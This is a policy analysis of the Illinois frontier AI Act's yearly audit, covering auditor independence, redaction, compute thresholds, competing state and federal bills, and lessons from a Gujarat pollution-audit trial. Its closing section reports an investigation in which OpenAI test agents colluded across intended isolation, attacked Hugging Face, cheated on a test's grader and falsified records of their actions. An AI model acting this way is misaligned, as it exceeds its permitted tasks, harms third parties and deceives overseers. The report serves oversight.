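The audit covers one section of the Act, which requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours or protects whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections.

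The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It doesn't need a licence, although California and Virginia have begun work on standards or licences for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

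The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Unlike the Digital Services Act, it doesn't ban auditors that recently sold the company related services, or set a ten-year limit on auditing the same company. A firm could perhaps help a developer write its framework and audit the developer a few months later, unless the "generally accepted auditing standards" the Act requires rule this out.

Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The text does not mention querying a model, examining its internals or interviewing staff, so auditors may have to argue that these are covered. Test logs and records of decisions usually matter more than the model in a compliance audit, but an auditor who doubts a test result cannot repeat the test without access to the model.

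The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These limits are reasonable for a file on biological weapons, but an auditor with no copies will struggle to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes. Auditors in other fields normally keep working papers. The Act exempts from public-records requests any working papers that reach the state, so the legislature seems to have expected AI auditors to keep them too.

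The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. The report lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

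The Act doesn't define "substantially complied" or set a level of assurance, whereas European platform auditors must reach reasonable assurance. If a framework promises 40 tests before each release and the developer runs 38, one auditor could call this substantial compliance and another could call it a material deviation, especially if the two missing tests concerned biological weapons.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

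A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessments, cybersecurity and internal use of models. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield promises in its framework to ask each new model 50 questions about making biological weapons. If a model gets at least 48 right, a committee will consider extra safeguards before release. Larkfield also says it will use outside assessors "where appropriate". Its next model gets 45 right, and nobody thinks an outside assessment is appropriate, so Larkfield releases the model without one and without convening the committee.

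The auditor finds that the framework covers all ten topics and is on the company's website, and confirms from the logs that staff ran the test as promised. The auditor concludes that Larkfield substantially complied. A model that gets 45 of the questions right might already be dangerous, but Larkfield did not break any promise by releasing it.

The Act doesn't forbid the auditor from writing that the threshold is too high, but the recommendations it requires are about compliance. A strict auditor might also argue that Larkfield has no framework at all, because the Act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The Act's text gives this argument only a little support, and making it would mean opposing the client that chose and pays the auditor.

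Suppose a competitor sets its threshold at 30 correct answers and promises not to release any model above it until an outside laboratory has repeated the test. It then releases a model that scored 35, a week before the laboratory finishes. The auditor must report this if it counts as a material deviation, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million because the company did not follow its own framework. Larkfield released a higher-scoring model with no outside test and owes nothing, so the Act gives developers a reason to promise less.

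Larkfield could also change its promise. If its model had scored 48, Larkfield could have raised the threshold to 50, released the model, and published the new framework with a justification up to 30 days later. The main deterrent is that journalists, customers and rival companies could read the justification.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the audit but notes that several developers' existing frameworks contain promises too vague to audit, such as that the company "may also solicit external expert input". An audit would still probably reveal whether Larkfield had skipped the test, and the review of internal controls might show that the person who marks the test reports to the head of sales.

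### Who sees the report

| Who | What they receive under the Act |
|---|---|
| Auditor | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted, subject to the developer's security rules |
| Emergency management agency and attorney general | The redacted audit report, incident reports, and the developer's summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Public | The framework, reports on new models, a summary of the audit and the redacted audit report |

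Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too. The Act therefore gives the state no right to the full text. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

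The Act exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently thought the state might sometimes obtain one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. It could volunteer the report, or the attorney general could presumably demand it during a lawsuit. But the attorney general may need to read the redacted parts to learn that there is a reason to sue.

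The developer chooses what to redact. It can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. A finding that the developer failed to follow its framework is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, but the evidence behind the finding might. The auditor is the only outsider who can compare the redacted and unredacted versions, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from objecting publicly.

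The Illinois Act gives auditors no right to tell readers that a developer has redacted informative evidence, or to say whether their findings depend significantly on redacted material. METR had both rights in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a voluntary assessment, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

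### The ban on misleading statements

The developer also produces the summary that most people will read instead of the report. The main protection against a flattering summary is the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what frontier developers say about catastrophic risk from their frontier models and how they manage it. For large frontier developers, it also covers statements about whether they carried out and complied with their frameworks. The ban has no separate start date, so it takes effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits.

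If Larkfield announced that independent auditors had confirmed its models were safe, it would probably break the rule, because the auditors checked only compliance. It could truthfully say that auditors had found that it substantially complied with its safety framework.

The ban is weaker in one respect than the rule the Federal Trade Commission applied to Workado. Workado broke that rule simply by lacking evidence for its claims. A statement violates the Illinois ban only if it is materially false or misleading, and the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban also does not cover most claims of truthfulness, because few false answers contribute to a catastrophe.

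The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

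### Powerful models below the threshold

The audit applies to a company, but most of what the auditor checks concerns the company's frontier models.

| Duty | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and fee | Large frontier developers | The company |
| Yearly audit | Large frontier developers | The company's compliance with the section on frameworks |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Its frontier models, including those it uses only internally |
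| Report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | Each new or substantially modified frontier model it releases |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Its frontier models |

This matters because a model can be among the most capable in the world without reaching 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The Illinois definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training run, but this probably doesn't bring those models up to 10^26. Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes training of this kind, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN,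 2026).

The law will probably still apply to Anthropic. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the company's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold. A single model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. Anthropic would then need an audit every year, but the Act would not require the framework to cover the company's smaller models, even if some of them were very good at hacking. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would not need an audit.

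The gap will widen if training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by the start of 2028, when the audits begin. The largest new models could still exceed the threshold, but a growing number of dangerous ones would not.

Epoch AI, a research group, also warns that laws often fail to count the computation used in newer training methods. One such method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. If the larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the smaller took 2 × 10^25, only the larger appears to be a frontier model under the Illinois definition. The framework must cover the larger model even if the company never releases it, but need not cover the smaller one that the public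 uses.

According to Third Way, a think tank, the EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of Illinois's, and officials can also designate a model below it because of what it can do. Illinois's emergency management agency has no such power. From 2029 it can recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report, but the legislature would have to pass them.

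The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, partly because rules based on a model's characteristics go out of date. The Illinois revenue test already does this in part. The legislature could also require a large developer's framework to cover every model it has that might pose a catastrophic risk, regardless of how much computation the model used. The developer would then have to test its smaller models for dangerous abilities to determine which ones the framework must cover. A separate trigger, perhaps based on AI research spending, could cover a company with no model above 10^26 operations.

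### What California and New York require instead

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make large developers publish safety frameworks, comply with them and report serious incidents. Their definitions are nearly the same as those in the Illinois law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The table combines comparisons from the law firms DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini and from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

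| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
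| What a federal law must match to stand in for the state's | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk assessment and audits |

New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but the requirement was removed during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center.

If Larkfield had operated under California's law and quietly skipped its 50 questions, it would have broken the law there too, but the state would probably have found out only if an employee spoke up, an incident exposed the omission or officials asked about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Illinois assigns much of the verification to a private firm, which can examine what officials may lack the staff or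 expertise to check.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois audit largely fits that view, since developers still write the rules that auditors apply.

### The arguments over the audit

At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the purpose was to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the bill would cover, endorsed it. Their support shows that they thought they could accept it, but a company that already publishes a framework gives up fairly little by agreeing to follow that framework.

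The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The Center for American Entrepreneurship objected in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that nobody had the infrastructure to do such audits credibly.

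The NYU Stern Center replies that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law will create demand for their skills, and that checking a company against its own framework is a modest task. This answer works well for clear promises, such as Larkfield's promise to run its test, but less well for vague ones. Europe's platform auditors had a detailed law and the backing of large accounting firms, yet they still checked the same duty in different ways. The Illinois Act doesn't require anyone to write an auditing standard before 2028, although the NYU Stern Center suggests that the state agency could publish non-binding guidance.

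Cost is a weaker objection. An audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level is estimated to cost at most $600,000, which is no more than 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law could cover. A deeper audit would cost more, but the developers closest to the frontier are also far richer.

Other critics object to states regulating AI at all. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to Levi and colleagues. OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the three states' laws into a federal law that overrides them (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Only Illinois requires the audit, so Congress could adopt what the three laws have in common and still end the audit requirement.

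California may add its own requirement first. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in November that Governor Gavin Newsom had proposed mandatory third-party oversight together with baseline safety standards for developers. If those standards set a maximum score on tests such as Larkfield's, an auditor could fail the company for setting its threshold too high.

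## Who may audit, and who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as online platforms in Europe and employers in New York City already do. The best evidence about how this arrangement affects auditors comes from a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported illegal pollution as legal. When somebody else chose and paid the auditors and checked their work, most of the false reports disappeared.

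### The trial in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The board could fine or close a plant over a bad report.

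Every four-person audit team needed degrees in relevant sciences and engineering, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But the board gave the reports little more than a formal review, because it believed they were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

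The experiment changed the system for about half of the plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the trial did not test a levy on the plants.

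Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, such as soot, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

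The table gives approximate results for all the air and water pollutants together.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeats | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported pollution more truthfully at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

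Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. More truthful reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

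### What the trial means for AI audits

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence from the trial suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay does little if nobody checks the auditor, who can keep it and still take money from the plant. Repeat readings do little to deter auditors if plants can still choose them, because auditors known to be lenient continue to win business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

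The old system in Gujarat suggests that licensing auditors may not solve the problem in AI. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could keep a client and threatened to disqualify those who filed false reports. These rules didn't work well because hardly anyone checked the auditors' figures and the plants still chose their own auditors.

AI auditors may depend on each client even more than plant auditors in Gujarat did. A team there could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one plant would lose about 7% of its work. If six AI developers needed an audit and four firms offered one, the average firm would have 1.5 clients. A firm with two clients could lose half its audit income by upsetting one of them.

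AI auditors are also harder to check than pollution auditors. Particulates have a legal limit, and a second team can take another sample from the same chimney. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way. For Larkfield, the invented developer in the Illinois example, a second auditor could put the same 50 biological weapons questions to the same saved version of the model and compare the scores. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second opinion, they would have a reason to give the most conventional answer.

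The number of audits matters too. If six developers were each audited once a year and a regulator repeated one in five of those audits, it would repeat about one a year. A firm that did one audit a year could expect a check only once every five years. The regulator could instead recheck a fifth of the findings in every audit, which is closer to what the colleges did in Gujarat.

Better incentives also don't give auditors knowledge they lack. The Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure particulates but needed an incentive to do it. An AI auditor who wants to report the truth may still miss a model's hidden dangerous ability.

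### Who chooses the auditor under AI laws

No AI audit law now in force, in New York City or in Europe, combines random assignment, pooled fees and routine rechecking.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Does the auditor need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random draw | A central pool | Yes |
| New York City hiring software | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | No |
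| EU online platforms | The platform | The platform | No |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), largest developers | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | Yes |

Most of these schemes have some rule about auditor independence, such as the Illinois ban on financial interests. But the audit fee itself gives an auditor a reason to please the company, and none of the AI schemes in the table removes that incentive.

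California has started with laws about the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two, which *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes as a framework for third-party audits. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

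No models are being audited yet under California's new AI laws, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that developers must now have an audit. De Boer reports that the registry does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029. Illinois developers will need their first auditors a year earlier. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors.

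A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would place evaluators assigned by the state, rather than chosen by the developer, inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state's emergency services office could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

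The bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. It would therefore cover some of the capable models that the Illinois Act misses. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects some technical fixes.

State assignment would share one benefit of random assignment in Gujarat, because developers could not shop for a lenient evaluator. Bauer-Kahan doesn't say in her summary who would pay. If the state set the fee and collected it from developers, evaluators would have little financial reason to please them, but a developer that negotiated the fee with its evaluator would regain some influence. The state would also need a fair way to choose evaluators, because officials could otherwise assign friendly or hostile ones depending on whether they like the company.

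### Licensed and unlicensed verifiers in Congress

Congress has several competing proposals. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill with two levels of outside checking, which depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI over the previous 36 months.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
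| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit and continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |

The IVO would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor. It would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Larkfield were big enough, an IVO could conclude that its threshold of 48 correct answers was too high, even if Larkfield had kept every promise in its framework.

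This would close the gap between following a policy and being safe, but it would give the IVO a very loose criterion. Suppose a model might speed up the search for new medicines but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster. The IVO would have to estimate the benefit and the danger, then decide how to weigh lives saved against lives lost. An IVO that wanted to keep its client could justify approving almost any model by making optimistic estimates of the medical benefit.

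An IVO could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. A Commerce Department official would license and oversee the IVOs, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the AI industry. But each developer would hire its own IVO, and the summary doesn't mention a fee pool or random assignment.

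Anthropic has circulated another draft bill. Under it, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite wording that would have overridden some state laws.

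Licensing lets the government exclude incompetent auditors and revoke the licences of dishonest ones. But it takes time to set up and could keep new firms out of a field that has too few. It also gives the official who grants licences power over auditors, which could be a problem if a government wanted particular answers about political bias, for example. Leaving the field open would avoid these problems, but a developer could then hire a firm with no track record. The evidence from Gujarat favours licensing only if someone regularly checks licensed auditors' work.

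The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from requiring frontier developers to undergo third-party audits, and its summary lists the Illinois law as one it would override. Newsweek describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft had not been introduced in Congress by early December. Either proposal could end state audit requirements, but the FRONTIER Act would at least replace them with a federal one.

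### A market for private regulators

Many of these proposals resemble one that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They propose having private companies compete to act as regulators, under a government that decides what those regulators must achieve.

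The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that could show a credible way to meet it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. Regulators might use different methods, such as frequent tests or monitoring software. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

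Unlike an auditor, a private regulator of this kind writes the detailed rules as well as checking whether developers follow them. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will lead to cheaper and better methods than a government agency would devise. A regulator that invented a quick, reliable test for dangerous abilities could win clients from slower rivals.

The scheme works best if the government can measure the outcome often. Self-driving cars have enough accidents for an official to compare regulators within a year or two, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the government allows each of six developers a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and careless regulators let the true risk rise to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 0.99^60, or about 55%, so regulators who allowed ten times the permitted risk could keep their licences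 for a decade.

The government would therefore have to judge regulators by something more common, such as near misses or test results. It would then be doing much of the technical work that the private regulators were supposed to take over.

Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator that still held a licence. Credit rating agencies are a close comparison, since many earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

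### How to stop developers shopping for leniency

If developers paid into a fund and a public body used it to pay auditors at a fixed rate, an auditor's next contract would depend less on giving the developer a good report. The cost is not a serious obstacle. If a moderately deep audit cost $2 million, a fund for six developers would need $12 million a year, and rechecking a fifth of the work might add $2.4 million. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so it has a way to collect such a fee.

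The public body would have to set the rate carefully. If it were too low, auditors couldn't afford to do the work, as happened under Gujarat's old system. The trial's rate covered the estimated cost of an audit plus a small margin, but AI audits vary much more than visits to textile plants. Auditors might need extra money to follow up something suspicious, and they should be able to get it without asking the developer.

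A weaker version would make clients pay before they know the result. In 2008 an agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies required upfront payment for ratings. This protects the agency's fee for the current job, but a disappointed client can still go elsewhere next time.

Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with that problem. A purely random draw could send cybersecurity specialists to examine biological risks, so the regulator could draw from a list of firms that have the right skills and no conflict of interest. If there were four firms in the market and two had recently advised the developer, the regulator would draw from the other two. The developer could probably guess who its auditor would be, but it still couldn't dismiss the auditor for an unfavorable report.

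Cooling-off periods limit what auditors can do for a client before and after an audit. European law imposes them on firms that audit platforms. A similar rule for individuals could bar auditors from working for a company for a year or two after auditing it. This would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but it would also make auditing less attractive to people whom AI companies would like to hire. A milder rule could require auditors to disclose any job offer from the developer and step aside from the audit while they consider it.

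Auditors also need oversight. The best-known model followed the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose accounts Arthur Andersen had approved while earning large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

Even with the board in place, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress did not require them to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of doing so. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

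An oversight board for AI would need experts who could repeat parts of an audit, and most such experts probably work for developers or auditors. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial, so they had no reason to protect or undermine a competitor. Universities might do the same for AI, as might the US government's testing centre if it had the staff.

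### The supply of auditors

Nobody has a reliable count of people who can audit a frontier developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI systems, has twelve member organisations (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). One is the Center for Democracy & Technology, better known for policy work, so membership doesn't mean an organisation could carry out a full audit. Other firms, including the accountants that audit online platforms in Europe, could enter the market.

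Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter from the forum in favour of standards for independent evaluators. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the number of auditors, since signing a letter requires no technical skill and the signatories included the head of a United Nations scientific panel. For comparison, 42 certified firms were auditing plants in the first year of the Gujarat trial, and they only had to measure a standard set of pollutants.

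Demand for evaluators could grow quickly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the letter that Johnson reported on, calls for every frontier company to have several evaluation organisations inside it, each with expertise in a different risk. Six companies with three evaluators each would create 18 placements, more than the forum has members. Some members could take several placements, but then a mistake or conflict of interest at one organisation would affect several companies' results.

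New laws would add other kinds of audit work. SB 27, another California bill introduced on 7 December, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risk. An independent body would have to verify the reports, according to Newsweek. It would need people who can read a data centre's records, and they may know nothing about biological weapons.

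None of these jobs has a generally accepted qualification. Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence", while Gujarat specified the degrees that each team needed and required at least two members to have a year's experience. A similar rule for AI might ask for a machine-learning engineer, a security specialist, an expert in the relevant danger and someone trained in auditing. It would exclude some weak firms, but a strict version might leave only a few organisations able to bid. A degree requirement also cannot fix a test that doesn't work, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the state of the science as well as evaluators' independence.

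A law can increase the supply of auditors by guaranteeing demand for audits, because firms are more likely to train auditors if they know they will be needed. It should also allow enough time for that training before audits become compulsory. Otherwise, developers will probably still get their reports, but some of the reports will be of little use because there won't be enough competent auditors.

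### Friends, funders and former colleagues

The leading experts on frontier AI tend to know one another, and many have worked for the companies they now examine or may want to later. Some of the best-known evaluators also have links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with people's money and careers. Its supporters have funded a lot of research on catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for being close to the movement.

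Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruists and share staff with the industry. The chief executive of one group, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder. A board member at METR, one of the best-known evaluators, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

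*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company and has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where living with or dating someone at the client would normally count as a conflict of interest.

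These links don't prove that an evaluator has softened a finding. Proving that would take something like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The direction of any influence is also unclear. Someone who joined an evaluator because they feared an AI catastrophe may be more likely to exaggerate a danger than to hide it. The shared outlook could still affect which questions evaluators ask, and lead them to spend more time on rogue AI than on false medical advice. A regulator could reduce this risk by using evaluators with different backgrounds and funders.

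An evaluator funded by donations instead of client fees can lose a developer's goodwill without going bankrupt. But a donor may own shares in an AI company, or stop paying if it dislikes the evaluator's work. A fee pool would avoid dependence on both the developer and the donor.

The forum has tried to deal with some of these conflicts. In its letter, the forum says that AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, and that no reward should depend on the findings. It also has a longer standard for third-party evaluations, called AEF-1.

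*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has left an AI company and given their shares to a sister who still works there. A relative who invested in the company also funds the evaluator's new organisation. During the evaluation, the sister offers the evaluator a job at four times their current salary.

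Most of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. The standard could cover employment over the previous two years instead of only current employment, include close relatives, and require donors to declare their investments. Stricter rules would exclude some experienced people, so a regulator might let them advise on technical questions but keep them out of the final decision.

An evaluator may also go easy on a company because it wants to be invited back. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and Gyges makes a similar point about METR, which has authority at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A fee pool wouldn't solve this problem, because the company could still shut the evaluator out. The evaluator needs either a legal right to stay or a regulator that will send in a replacement if the company tells it to leave.

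## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside their offices. No law required this, and either company could later withdraw its permission. These arrangements give an early idea of what a mandatory audit would require, including access to internal records and the right to publish unwelcome findings.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish AI models. OpenAI then invited in the evaluator METR. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They describe their findings and the terms they worked under in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

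The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either. The investigators could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

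The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The test probably contributed to this behaviour, because its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

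According to an earlier summary in The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Securing the answers would do little to prevent another attack by agents that are trying to fool the grader.

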